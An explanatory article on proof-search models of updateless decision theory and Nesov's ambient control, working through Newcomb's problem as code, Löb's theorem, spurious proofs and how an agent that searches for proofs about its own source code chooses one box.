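# Proof-search models of updateless decision theory and ambient control

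## Background: choosing an action inside a program that is already fixed

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions, given its beliefs and values. A textbook problem usually comes with a table that lists the actions, the possible states of the world and a payoff for each combination. The proof-search models have no such table. Instead, the agent is a computer program, the world is a larger program that contains or depends on it, and the agent works out where its actions lead by searching for mathematical proofs. Vladimir Slepnev, Vladimir Nesov, Benja Fallenstein and others built these models between 2010 and 2013, mostly in posts on the web forum LessWrong, as exact versions of a proposal by Wei Dai that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

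Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) posed the problem in the form used in later models. The world program, U(), takes no inputs and returns a number, the utility of what happens when it runs. It calls the agent program, A(), which also takes no inputs and returns a number representing an action. Both programs are deterministic, and A() has access to the source code of both. The task is to write a single A() that makes U() return as high a number as possible for a variety of world programs that A()'s designer has not seen.

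U() has no parameter for the agent to set. Its code fixes its output, and because that code includes the code of A(), the action the agent has to choose is already fixed too. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, avoids this problem by leaving the agent out of its model of the world. According to LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory*, it treats the decision as if nothing had caused it. Here, the model includes all of the agent's code. A() also can't run U() to see its output, because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, without end.

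### Newcomb's problem as code

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, one with 1,000 dollars in it and one with either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. It may take the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A reliable predictor has already filled the second box, and put the million there only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the first box alone. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) has the problem as a program of three lines:

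```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call of A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same deterministic code, so they return the same answer. If A() returns 1, the second box holds the million and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() returns 2, the second box is empty and U() returns 1,000. U() never returns 1,001,000, the payoff for taking both boxes when both are full, or 0, the payoff for taking only the second box when it is empty.

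Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent does here. The boxes are already full or empty, so taking both yields 1,000 more whatever they hold, which is why causal decision theory recommends it. A critical essay, *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends that choice for a variant with transparent boxes, while granting that most people who take both leave with 1,000 dollars and almost everyone who takes one leaves with a million. The code sets a standard of success, the number that U() returns, and by that standard an agent program that returns 1 does a thousand times better than one that returns 2. This does not settle the dispute, because a defender of taking both boxes can accept the arithmetic and deny that it measures rationality.

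### What updateless decision theory left open

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had already asked how a decision algorithm that knows its own source code should choose its output. His algorithm cares about a list of world programs, and for each output that it might return it considers what would follow logically for the way those programs run. The consequences reach every program that calls the algorithm, and also any program that calls a differently written algorithm with provably the same output. When an observation comes in, the algorithm does not recalculate the probabilities of the world programs, which is where the word "updateless" comes from. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, condensed the rule into a formula. On input X, the algorithm returns the output Y with the greatest value of

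EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · V(E),

where the sum runs over the possible execution histories E of the world programs, V(E) is the utility of a history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y.

The difficult part is specifying M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" (others soon said "module"). Dai assumed that the algorithm had one and listed the handling of uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem. Until M is specified, the theory doesn't recommend any particular action. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if M predicts the million after action 1 and both boxes if M predicts it after action 2, and the formula allows either prediction. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) credits Slepnev with an explicit algorithm for this step, which searches for theorems of the form "A() =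 a implies U() = u". Nesov called the resulting approach ambient decision theory, and LessWrong's glossary entry *Ambient Decision Theory* defines it by this replacement of the module with first-order logic.

### The logic that takes the module's place

A formal system S consists of axioms and rules of inference, both exact enough for a machine to check whether a line is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction for every formula of its language. One of its theorems is "1 + 1 = 2". Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, and programs and their runs can be coded the same way. "A() = 1" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, which says that some number codes a finished run of A() with the output 1.

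A proof in S is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If "P" and "P implies Q" are axioms, the list "P", "P implies Q", "Q" is a proof of Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that one can always decide mechanically whether a given list is a proof. A program can therefore search for proofs simply by going through all lists of formulas, from the shortest upwards, and keeping the ones that are proofs.

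S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, such as "A() = 1" and "A() ≠ 1". S is sound if it proves only true statements about numbers and programs. If A() returns 1 and S proves "A() = 2", then S is unsound. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. The difference is easy to miss. In the 2011 post, Slepnev first wrote that a certain proof would make S inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the mistake.

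In these systems, "implies" means material implication. "P implies Q" is false if P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. P and Q need not be related. For example, "7 is even implies 7 is greater than 1,000" is true because 7 is odd. Similarly, once S proves "not P", it also proves "P implies Q" for any Q, because "P implies Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q". An inconsistent system proves both P and "not P" for some P. It can therefore prove "P implies Q" and then Q itself, so it proves every statement in its language.

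Two theorems limit what S can prove about its own proofs. Here □P is the arithmetical statement that S proves P, meaning that some number codes a proof of P in S. The symbol ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as "0 = 1", so □⊥ is the statement that S is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system containing elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, "not □⊥". Peano arithmetic, for instance, cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, although the usual axioms of set theory can. The theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound, namely Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new axiom is false, but adding it produces no contradiction because Peano arithmetic cannot refute it.

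If an agent that reasons in S has proved that action 2 leads to 1,000, it still cannot prove that no other theorem assigns action 2 a different value. An inconsistent S would prove every such theorem, so proving that even one is missing would prove S consistent, which S cannot do. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post had wondered why the agent does not use the two theorems about Newcomb's problem to conclude that it won't take both boxes, and then derive a contradiction. The reader realized that the agent would need the consistency of its own system as a premise, and has no proof of it.

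Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general: if S proves "□P implies P", then S proves P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* shows why this is surprising. Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, so "□P implies P" is true for every P, yet Peano arithmetic proves it only when it also proves P. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is ⊥. "□⊥ implies ⊥" is the same statement as "not □⊥", so a system that proved it would also prove ⊥.

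Gödel's theorem also implies Löb's. Assume that S proves "□P implies P" but does not prove P. Then adding "not P" to S as an axiom gives a consistent system, T. Since T proves both "not P" and "□P implies P", it proves "not □P", the statement that S does not prove P. T also proves that if S does not prove P, then T is consistent, because the short argument for this can be carried out within T. So T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that, so the assumption is false.

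Löb's theorem applies to a program that searches through all the proofs in S and returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof that it returns 1. Call the statement that the program returns 1 P. S can prove from the code that if P has a proof in S, the program returns 1, which is "□P implies P". By Löb's theorem, S then proves P, so the search finds a proof and the program returns 1. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, says that the theorem recurs in the institute's research because this kind of self-reference arises whenever an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

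The last item is a device that nobody can build. If S proves P, a search through the proofs of S will eventually find a proof. If S does not prove P, the search never stops, so a search that is still running does not show which case holds. A machine can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic, but no algorithm decides for every statement whether it is on the list. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program ever stops. To learn whether S proves P, one asks the oracle about the program that goes through the proofs of S and stops at the first proof of P. Slepnev's 2011 model, whose basic idea he credits to Nesov and himself, uses the oracle only for such questions, as a provability oracle. An agent without one has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and Slepnev disliked that limit because it is a "magic constant" that one cannot derive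 from the world program.

### Why truth cannot rank the actions

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem A() returns 1. Then "A() = 2" is false, so every implication that begins with it is true. These include "A() = 2 implies U() = 0" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000", although no line of U() could produce a billion. Slepnev gives the example that, in a deterministic universe, it is true that any action except the actual one would have caused Santa to appear. The sensible "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000" is also true, but its truth doesn't distinguish it from the others.

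An agent could do very badly by relying on implications that are all true. A comment under Slepnev's earlier post gives the example of a world program that returns 1,000 if A() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent has a mathematical intuition module that assigns a probability of almost 1 to two statements, "A() = 1 implies U() = 1" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 5". The agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and gets 5, when it could have had 1,000. Both statements are true, the first because A() does not return 1 and the second because U() does return 5. The commenter had once hoped to identify good modules by how little probability they assign to false statements, but this module meets that criterion. Accuracy is therefore not enough to specify what Dai left open. The reply to the comment placed the difference between truth and provability at "the heart of decision theory".

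Provability does separate the statements, at least at first. If A() is replaced by 1 in the code of U(), the three lines yield 1,000,000; if it is replaced by 2, they yield 1,000. S can therefore prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000" without any information about how A() works. No such calculation yields 1,000,000,000. Together with the proof that gives 1,000 for the same action, a proof of "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000" would show that A() does not return 2, so anyone able to prove this implication could also prove something about the agent's own decision.

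But if A() is an ordinary program that halts, S can prove "A() ≠ 2" by tracing the run of A() step by step to the output 1. S can then prove that A() = 2 implies the billion as easily as it can prove that A() = 2 implies the 1,000. Such spurious proofs are valid. An agent that ranks its actions by what it proves is therefore better off than one that ranks them by what is true only if it decides before it finds a proof of its decision, or if its design prevents S from having such a proof.

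## Building an agent that proves theorems about its own source code

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* ranks its actions by what it can prove. Because it searches only proofs up to a fixed length, it decides before it can find a proof of its own decision. It checks all of these proofs, collects every theorem of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", and returns the action from the theorem with the largest u. Slepnev described this in only a few sentences, remarking that the program could be written in any ordinary programming language. He left most of the steps to standard results about programs and proofs.

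### How a program obtains its own text

A() has to search for theorems about A(), so it needs its own source code as data. It can't simply contain a quoted copy of its text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The solution is to store a template with a gap in it and then to fill the gap with the template. In Python:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
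me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores the template in t. Inside the template, %r marks the gap, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign. The second line puts the template, quotation marks included, into its own gap, so the variable me now holds the exact text of all three lines. The third line prints 67, the number of characters in the program, but it could do anything else that a program can do with a text.

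Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, and they call the technique quining. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, guarantees that the technique works for any procedure that accepts a program's text as input. For each such procedure, there is a program that does, without that input, exactly what the procedure does when given that program's own text.

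For A(), the procedure is the proof search. The text of U() is a few lines describing Newcomb's problem, followed by the text of A(). A() can therefore construct it by storing those lines and appending its own text. Slepnev had already used quining in *AI cooperation in practice*, which he posted as Cousin it. The program in that post contains a function that searches all proofs up to a maximum length and reports whether one proves a given claim about the program itself.

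According to *Identity and quining in UDT*, quining is more than a convenience in the usual form of updateless decision theory, because the agent uses its own source code to work out which parts of the universe its decision affects. It is therefore unclear which decision theory suits agents that lack access to their source code, as humans seem to.

### From program text to formula

To write "A() = 1" as a statement of arithmetic, let e be the number that codes the text of A(). A finished run of a program is a list of machine states that begins with the starting state and ends with a halt and some output. Each state after the first follows from the one before it by the rules of the programming language. A single number n can code the whole list. Kleene's T predicate is a relation that holds between e and n exactly when n codes a finished run of program e. A machine can check this by going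 through the list state by state. "A() = 1" then means that the T predicate holds between e and some n, and that the run coded by n outputs 1. "U() = 1,000" has the same form, with the number that codes U() in place of e and 1,000 in place of 1.

S proves two general facts about such formulas that the rest of the construction needs. First, a program never has two different outputs, because each state of a run determines the next, so "A() = 2" implies "A() ≠ 1". Second, if a program halts with output a, S can prove that it does, using a proof that writes out the run and checks each step. Such a proof is at least as long as the run.

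### The search

With these pieces, the agent looks like this:

```
def A():
    me    = the text of A(), by quining
    world = the text of U(), built from me
    best_action  = 0
    best_utility = minus infinity
    for each string s of at most N symbols, shortest first:
        if s is a proof in S:
            if the last line of s reads "A() = a implies U() = u":
                if u > best_utility:
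                    best_utility = u
                    best_action  = a
    return best_action
```

In the line the program looks for, "A()" and "U()" stand for the formulas built from me and world, and a and u are particular numbers. N is the proof limit. An alphabet of k symbols has kⁿ strings of n symbols, so the list of strings is finite. Most are gibberish, and the program discards every string that is not a proof.

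The search never runs A() or U(). It treats their source code as data and only inspects a finite list of strings, so it always halts. If U() makes two identical agents play a game against each other, it runs A() twice, and each run works through the same finite list and stops. One reader of Slepnev's post had worried that the two agents might call each other forever.

The natural theorems about A() mention its text, which contains N, so increasing N also lengthens their proofs. But if numbers are written compactly in S, for example in decimal, making N ten times as large adds only one digit to the text of A() and lengthens the proofs only slightly, so N soon exceeds their length.

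If no string matches, the program above returns 0. Slepnev, replying to a reader, suggested either returning 0 or choosing a random action in this case. The search continues even after it has found a theorem for every action, because an agent that acts on the first theorem it finds can choose the worse action.

### The two proofs in Newcomb's problem

For the three-line U() of Newcomb's problem, the proof for taking only the second box assumes that A() returns 1 and follows the code:

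```
1. A() = 1                            assumption
2. box2 = 1000000                     from 1 and the definition of box2
3. U() = box2                         from 1 and the return line
4. U() = 1000000                      from 2 and 3
5. A() = 1 implies U() = 1000000      from 1 to 4
```

The proof for taking both boxes needs one more line:

```
1. A() = 2                            assumption
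2. A() ≠ 1                            from 1: a program has only one output
3. box2 = 0                           from 2 and the definition of box2
4. U() = box1 + box2                  from 2 and the return line
5. U() = 1000                         from 3, 4 and box1 = 1000
6. A() = 2 implies U() = 1000         from 1 to 5
```

These proofs are much longer in the language of S, because each line expands into statements about coded runs, but their structure stays the same. Line 1 of the first proof becomes the statement that there is a finished run of A() with output 1, and the later lines construct from that run a finished run of U() with output 1,000,000. Neither proof depends on how A() works, so replacing A() with any other program would change only the number e.

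Both proofs are natural, meaning that they follow how U() uses the action and do not start by proving that the agent doesn't take it. If N is large enough for both, the search finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so A() returns 1 unless the search also finds a higher value. The two proofs do not rule that out. A spurious proof of "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000" would make the agent take both boxes, and the program has no way to distinguish spurious proofs from natural ones.

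### Why the agent gets the million

Assume S is sound and the natural proofs fit within the limit. Let u* be the highest utility that a natural proof assigns to any action, and let "A() = a implies U() = u" be the theorem the agent acts on.

1. The search covers every proof of at most N symbols, so it finds the natural proofs too. Since the agent picks the theorem with the highest utility, u is at least u*.
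2. The agent returns a, which makes "A() = a" true.
3. S is sound, so the theorem is true. An implication that is true and has a true premise also has a true conclusion. Therefore U() = u, and U() is at least u*.

In Newcomb's problem u* is 1,000,000. U() can only return 1,000 or 1,000,000, so it returns 1,000,000, and A() returns 1. The search therefore never found the theorem that action 2 yields a billion. If it had, the agent would have acted on that theorem or on one with an even higher utility, and U() would have returned at least a billion, which its code rules out. The program doesn't need a test for spurious proofs, because a spurious proof depends on the agent not taking the action, so the agent never acts on one.

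Slepnev called the reason that the algorithm works "very weird" and described most of its theorems as resting on false premises. A reader correctly objected to this description. Most of the theorems do begin with a false "if", since A() returns only one action, but the agent never uses "A() = 2" as a premise. It uses only the whole implication, which is true. The algorithm looks less paradoxical once we see that an agent with a sound S reasons only from true statements.

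The argument needs only the consistency of S, which is weaker than soundness, at least when U() halts. Slepnev himself appealed to consistency. Suppose the highest utility in the search comes from the theorem "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000", but U() returns 1,000. The agent returns 2, and S can prove "A() = 2" and "U() = 1,000" by tracing the two runs. From "A() = 2" and the theorem, S can also prove "U() = 1,000,000,000". A program has only one output, so S is inconsistent. The traces are far longer than N, but a consistent system has no proof of a contradiction, however long.

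None of this establishes what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* considered a search that yields "A() = 1 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". The argument shows that A() will return 2 and that U() will return 1,000, but it doesn't show in any similar sense that U() would have returned 5 if the agent had chosen 1. The commenter saw no clear meaning in that last claim beyond the fact that the search had found the theorem. He also doubted that this could do harm, since he didn't think anyone could build a world program in which the agent intuitively fails to optimize, except by making the proofs too long for the limit.

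The value of the guarantee also depends on u*. If U() depends only on A()'s output, one can compute the true payoff of every action by following the code of U(), and u* is the highest payoff any agent program could achieve. Slepnev conceded that "all bets are off" once U() inspects the agent's source code or measures how long it takes to decide. Such a world program could penalize one particular agent whatever it returned, so no A() does well in all such programs.

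### Two proven utilities for one action

Another reader gave a different argument for the same result. Let x be the action that the agent takes and y the other one. "A() = x" is true, so a consistent S assigns only one utility to x. If S assigned two utilities to y, it could prove that y leads to a contradiction, since U() can't return both. S could therefore prove any utility for y, including one higher than the utility of x. The agent would then take y, but it takes x. So S assigns exactly one utility to each action. The two natural theorems are the only ones, and the agent takes one box.

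This conclusion is stronger than that of the first argument, which shows only that no theorem in the search promises more than a million. The first argument allows a theorem that assigns 7 to action 2, which would be harmless. The second rules out such a theorem, so the agent finds only one outcome for each action, including those it will not take. *Controlling Constant Programs* presents the same point under the heading that consequences "appear consistent", with the example of an agent that proves both 1,000 and 2,000 for taking both boxes. Action 2 would then imply a contradiction, which in Nesov's words "normally can't happen". A reader asked why not, since deriving a contradiction from a statement is the standard way to refute it.

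The answer depends on the proof limit, which the second argument ignores. That argument assumes that the agent finds everything that follows from its theorems. But deriving a new theorem from two old ones takes a longer proof. Suppose the natural proof for action 2 has m symbols, and a rival proof that assigns 2,000 to the same action has k symbols. Combining them into a proof of "A() = 2 implies U() = 2,000,000" takes c more symbols. If m + k + c were at most the limit N, the agent would find the combined proof and take an action that it had proved to yield at least two million, which is impossible. A rival proof must therefore have more than N − m − c symbols.

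So the second argument needs spare room below the limit. It fails near the limit because a long spurious proof may still assign a second utility to action 2. The first argument only requires the natural proofs to fit within the limit. It also covers the rival theorems near the limit, because it claims only that they can't assign a utility higher than the million.

### Why the agent cannot foresee its choice

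Anyone who accepts that S is sound can now predict that A() returns 1. A() can read the same two programs, but if it could prove this during its search, spurious proofs about action 2 would follow.

S can formalize most of this reasoning. It can prove that the two natural proofs exist and fit within the limit, and it can conclude from the code of A() that the best utility found in the search is at least 1,000,000. To derive "A() = 1", it must also prove that no other proof of at most N symbols derives a higher utility for action 2. Outside observers rule this out by relying on the soundness, or at least the consistency, of S, which S can't prove itself. An observer who reasons in a stronger system can prove it, so set theory is enough to predict an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic.

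The agent, however, needs only a limited form of consistency, concerning proofs of at most N symbols. S can prove this by checking every string up to that length, which Gödel's theorem does not rule out. A commenter on the 2010 post pointed out that Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of any given finite set of its statements, although it cannot prove the general claim that every such set is consistent. So S does prove "A() = 1", but the proof is too long for the agent to use. If "A() = 1" had a proof of j symbols, then c more symbols would turn it into a proof of "A() = 2 implies U() = 2,000,000". With j + c at most N, the search would find that theorem and the agent would act on it, even though U() cannot return 2,000,000. Every proof of "A() = 1" must therefore have more than N − c symbols. The obvious proof, which traces the run of A(), is vastly longer than that because the run examines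 more than kᴺ strings.

One reader tried to describe the agent with a few axioms instead of a program. One axiom stated that the agent maximizes utility: if action a implies utility u, action b implies utility v, and u is greater than v, then the agent does not take b. The reader saw no reason why an agent should not know this about itself. A reply showed that the axiom leads to a contradiction in Newcomb's problem. Together with the natural theorems about the utility of each action, it yields "A() ≠ 2". Since a false statement implies anything, A() = 2 then implies a utility of a billion. A billion is more than the million from action 1, so by the same axiom the agent does not take action 1 either, although it has to take one of the two.

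The reply concluded that the rule which turns arguments into actions should not be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. S does have access to the code of A(), which contains the rule, but the code's version covers only implications with a proof of at most N symbols, whereas the axiom covers all true implications. S can include the code's version without contradiction because it can't prove, within the limit, which implications the search will find.

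The program in *AI cooperation in practice*, by contrast, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and tries other numbers only if it doesn't. Slepnev showed that it returns 1 even with a limit on the length of proofs, by adding length limits to the proof of Löb's theorem. A single proof determines this program's output, so the output can be derived in S from the statement that the proof exists. The utility maximizer's output also depends on the absence of proofs, which S has no short way to establish.

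### What Slepnev conceded

The program is easy to write but impractical to run, because it has too many possible proofs to search. A minimal language for arithmetic has about 16 symbols, including one to separate the lines of a proof. That gives about 10¹²⁰ strings of 100 symbols, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even the formula "A() = 1" takes more than 100 symbols when written out in full, because it contains the agent's whole source code as a number. When a reader said that the search could not handle even Newcomb's problem, Slepnev agreed that it was "all completely impractical". He thought that a more realistic agent might listen to proofs instead of searching for them, for instance by reading books on game theory.

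The same reader asked what the search adds to the much simpler method of replacing each call of A() in U() with a constant, running the result, and choosing the constant with the highest payoff. Slepnev answered, "Admittedly, not much", except that the search also detects another program in U() if it provably returns the same value as A(). He wanted to show that a deterministic agent with perfect knowledge of itself and the world can still consider several actions, and so to give a precise meaning to saying that it "could" take any of them, not to offer an efficient algorithm. The search does this because an action is an option for A() if it occurs in a theorem of the right form, and the agent can't find a proof that it won't take that action.

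Another problem is that some world programs are too complicated for any short proof. One commenter proposed letting the agent use unproven assumptions. It would look for theorems of the form "X and A() = a imply U() = u", where X is any assumption, and average the utilities for each action, giving longer assumptions less weight. Slepnev replied that X could be the statement "false", which is very short and implies every utility, and the commenter accepted that the proposal did not work as it stood.

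Slepnev's last concession was that he had explained only what an agent could do itself. He warned that an agent who reasons about another in the same way "will fail miserably". For example, let B() be a program that only returns 1, and let A() look for theorems of the form "B() = 2 implies U() = u". S refutes "B() = 2" in a short proof, so the search finds such a theorem for practically every u that fits within the limit. When A() reasons about its own actions, a theorem with an absurdly high utility would lead it to take the action and so expose S as inconsistent. But B() returns 1 whatever A() proves, so nothing rules out the absurd theorems about B().

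The difficulty also affects games between two agents of this kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two identical agents can prove that they will act alike, so they cooperate. A reader hoped to extend this to agents whose payoffs differ slightly. Suppose there is a short proof that one cooperates if and only if the other does. Then each can prove that cooperating leads to the better of the two joint outcomes, so both cooperate, which makes the supposition true. If S could prove this chain of reasoning, a version of Löb's theorem would give the short proof, and the agents would cooperate.

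Slepnev found the gap at "so both cooperate". To prove that step, S would have to show that neither agent finds a theorem that defecting yields more, which again amounts to assuming its own consistency. As far as he could see, making the payoffs slightly unequal "breaks everything". He did not expect a simple repair. If an algorithm maximized its own utility and also did well in every game, playing it against itself would determine one fair division for every bargaining problem. From what he had read of game theory, Slepnev thought such a solution extremely unlikely to exist.

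## Ambient control: how a decision determines the output of a fixed program

Slepnev conceded that his proof search adds little to the method of replacing each call to A() with a constant, except when U() contains another program that provably returns the same value as A(). Nesov built his account of control around that exception. *Controlling Constant Programs* starts from the usual control problem, in which the controller sets a variable, a function maps that variable to an outcome, and the outcomes are ranked. U() has no such variable. Even its calls to A() don't count as one, since anyone can replace them with the code of A(). Nesov calls a program without inputs a constant program and asks in what sense A() can control one.

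### Three versions of Newcomb's problem

Nesov takes over Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, in which A() supplies both the prediction and the choice, under the name world(). His second version gives the prediction to a different program:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The program agent2() returns the same output as A() but can otherwise differ from it. This is closer to the original story, in which the predictor need not run an exact copy of the person who chooses.

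Replacing calls with constants fails here. Only one call of A() is visible, and changing it from 1 to 2 adds 1,000 to whatever box2 holds. An agent using this method therefore returns 2, as does agent2(), and the agent gets 1,000. When a reader of Nesov's post suggested the method, Nesov pointed to world2(). The proof search succeeds if S can prove within the limit that agent2() and A() return the same value. It then derives an empty second box from "A() = 2" and a full one from "A() = 1", as in world().

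*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) describes a causal decision theorist who makes the same mistake. This agent evaluates as much of U() as it can, replaces every function that takes too long to run with an unknown variable, and chooses the best value for its own variable given some probability distribution over the others. In world(), both calls go to the agent's own function, so there is only one variable. Setting it to 1 gives 1,000,000 and setting it to 2 gives 1,000, so even a causal agent takes one box, as the poster agrees in the discussion. In world2(), agent2() has its own variable. If the agent believes with probability p that agent2() returns 1, it expects 1,000,000p from one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 from two. It therefore prefers two boxes for every p, even though world2() poses the same problem as world().

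Nesov's third version passes the action to the world program as a parameter:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

A() computes an action, and world3() receives it. The problem is still the same, but now it looks like an ordinary control problem with an ordinary control variable. The values of world3() depend on what agent2() returns:

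| Output of agent2() | world3(1) | world3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

In both rows, action 2 pays 1,000 more than action 1. Someone who treats world3() as a given function of its parameter compares the two payoffs within a row and takes both boxes. But agent2() returns whatever A() returns, so the decision selects the row as well as the column, and the only possible payoffs are 1,000,000 in the first row and 1,000 in the second. Nesov calls the tendency to count only the dependence shown in the problem statement "explicit dependence bias". He considers showing a dependence this way harmful even when it is accurate, because it draws attention away from the equally important dependence on agent2().

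To fix this, he defines a program world3′() that takes no inputs and just returns world3(A()). Substituting the code of world3() turns it into world2(). Because there is no longer a parameter to favour, the agent has to work out from the two programs every way in which the output depends on its decision.

A commenter in a later thread thought the examples showed only bad programming. He called the references to the agent inside these world programs "parameters in disguise" and said confusion arises when a programmer mixes them with declared parameters. He proposed that a world program receive the agent's strategy as an input and contain no other reference to the agent's choices. Nesov asked how anyone could enforce this rule. Suppose someone copies the code of A(), renames every symbol, scrambles the result, and runs it inside several layers of emulators, within a program that also simulates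 a planet with a few billion people. A compiler will find no undefined symbol, yet the output still depends on what A() decides. The commenter answered that whoever writes the world program can't do this because the strategy does not exist yet at that point. Nesov replied that copying the agent requires its code, not its strategy, and added that "we don't get to choose the real world".

The commenter's rule works well for textbook problems, because whoever writes the problem knows where the agent occurs and can declare it. But a writer who follows the rule has already found every dependence, and Nesov wants the agent to do that.

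### Statements that a decision makes true

The code of U() fixes its output, but A() may not be able to infer it. A() starts with some facts about programs and can prove others. It can't determine the truth of most statements it can't prove. Statements about its own decision, such as "A() = 1", are an exception, because the agent can determine their truth "any way it likes" by returning one number or another. When it makes such a statement true, it also makes the statement's consequences true. If A() has proved "A() = 1 implies world2() = 1,000,000" and returns 1, it thereby determines that world2() returns 1,000,000.

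Nesov calls a proven statement that justifies an action a moral argument. His example for taking one box joins two implications:

A() = 1 implies world2() = 1,000,000, and A() = 2 implies world2() = 1,000.

Only the implication for the chosen action has a true premise, so only that implication determines the output. Nesov's sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), applies the name to each implication separately.

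As Nesov told a reader, the agent doesn't need an axiom to get from the joint statement to action 1, because that step is built into its program.

The form of a moral argument matters for the same reason. S trivially proves "A() = A() implies U() = U()", but the agent can't act on this. A() can execute the instruction "return 1" but not "return whatever A() returns", even though the latter correctly describes the right action. In the sequel, Nesov therefore requires the possible actions to come from a fixed list of formulas that the agent can recognize as text and act on directly. The number 1 and the expression "A()" may denote the same thing, and deciding means getting from "A()" to 1 without a proof that they are equal.

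### Why untaken actions seem to have consequences

If A() takes one box in world2(), then "world2() = 1,000" is false, and because the program has no inputs, it is as impossible as "1 + 1 = 3". Yet the agent has a theorem that "A() = 2" implies "world2() = 1,000". If it keeps reasoning from "A() = 2", it derives that the second box is empty and the payoff is 1,000, and it normally reaches no contradiction within the proof limit. These statements therefore look like a consistent description of a world in which the agent took both boxes.

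Nesov proposes this as a reduction of the idea of a possible world. In the sequel, he uses the term for the outcomes that appear in moral arguments the agent has proved. The problem statement does not have to list these worlds, because the agent recovers them from the definitions of A() and U(). Nobody has to assign values to them either. The agent only cares about what U() actually returns, and Nesov calls the apparent value of the alternatives an "artifact of the structure of moral arguments".

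The illusion breaks down if the agent knows too much. As the previous section showed, it can't have a short proof of its own action. The sequel adds that it can't have a short proof of the outcome either, if its actions seem to lead to different outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, the argument goes like this:

```
1. U() = 1000000                      suppose the agent has proved this
2. A() = 2 implies U() = 1000         the natural proof
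3. A() = 2 implies a contradiction    from 1 and 2
4. A() = 2 implies U() = 2000000      from 3
```

If all four lines fitted within the limit, the search would find line 4, but if S is consistent, the search never finds a utility higher than U() can return. So the agent has no proof of line 1 short enough for the other three lines to fit within the limit too, and A() can't control an outcome that it can compute in advance.

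Knowing the outcome does no harm if U() returns 5 whatever the agent does. Both moral arguments then give 5 as the outcome, and a proof of "U() = 5" conflicts with neither. Nesov calls such a definition constant with respect to the agent, since it generates only one possible world. By this test, control depends on what the agent can prove as well as on the world program, so one agent may be able to control a U() that another cannot.

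Nesov gave a further answer to the reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* who had proposed utility maximization as an axiom. He said that an agent can know that it maximizes utility, but can't use this fact to work out how the outcome depends on its decision. He did not regard this as a handicap, because the decision depends on what the agent finds out about that dependence, so there is no decision to take into account until the search is over.

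### Inferring the dependence instead of drawing it

Nesov chose the name "ambient control" because the agent acts on the world program through every part whose behaviour follows from statements about the agent's decision, rather than from any particular location. He writes that "the agent is nowhere and everywhere" before it has worked out which parts these are.

He meant this literally, as a comment he had left under Slepnev's post shows. In his example, a world program for Newcomb's problem makes the prediction with one program, agent1(), and the choice with another, agent2(), while the agent knows its own code in a third form, agent3(). If the agent can prove that agent1() and agent2() return the same value as agent3(), it decides exactly as before, even though its own code appears nowhere in the world program. Slepnev replied that he had left this idea out to avoid burdening his post.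 Citing the need for care about ethics and priority, he said he would much prefer Nesov and Dai to write about it.

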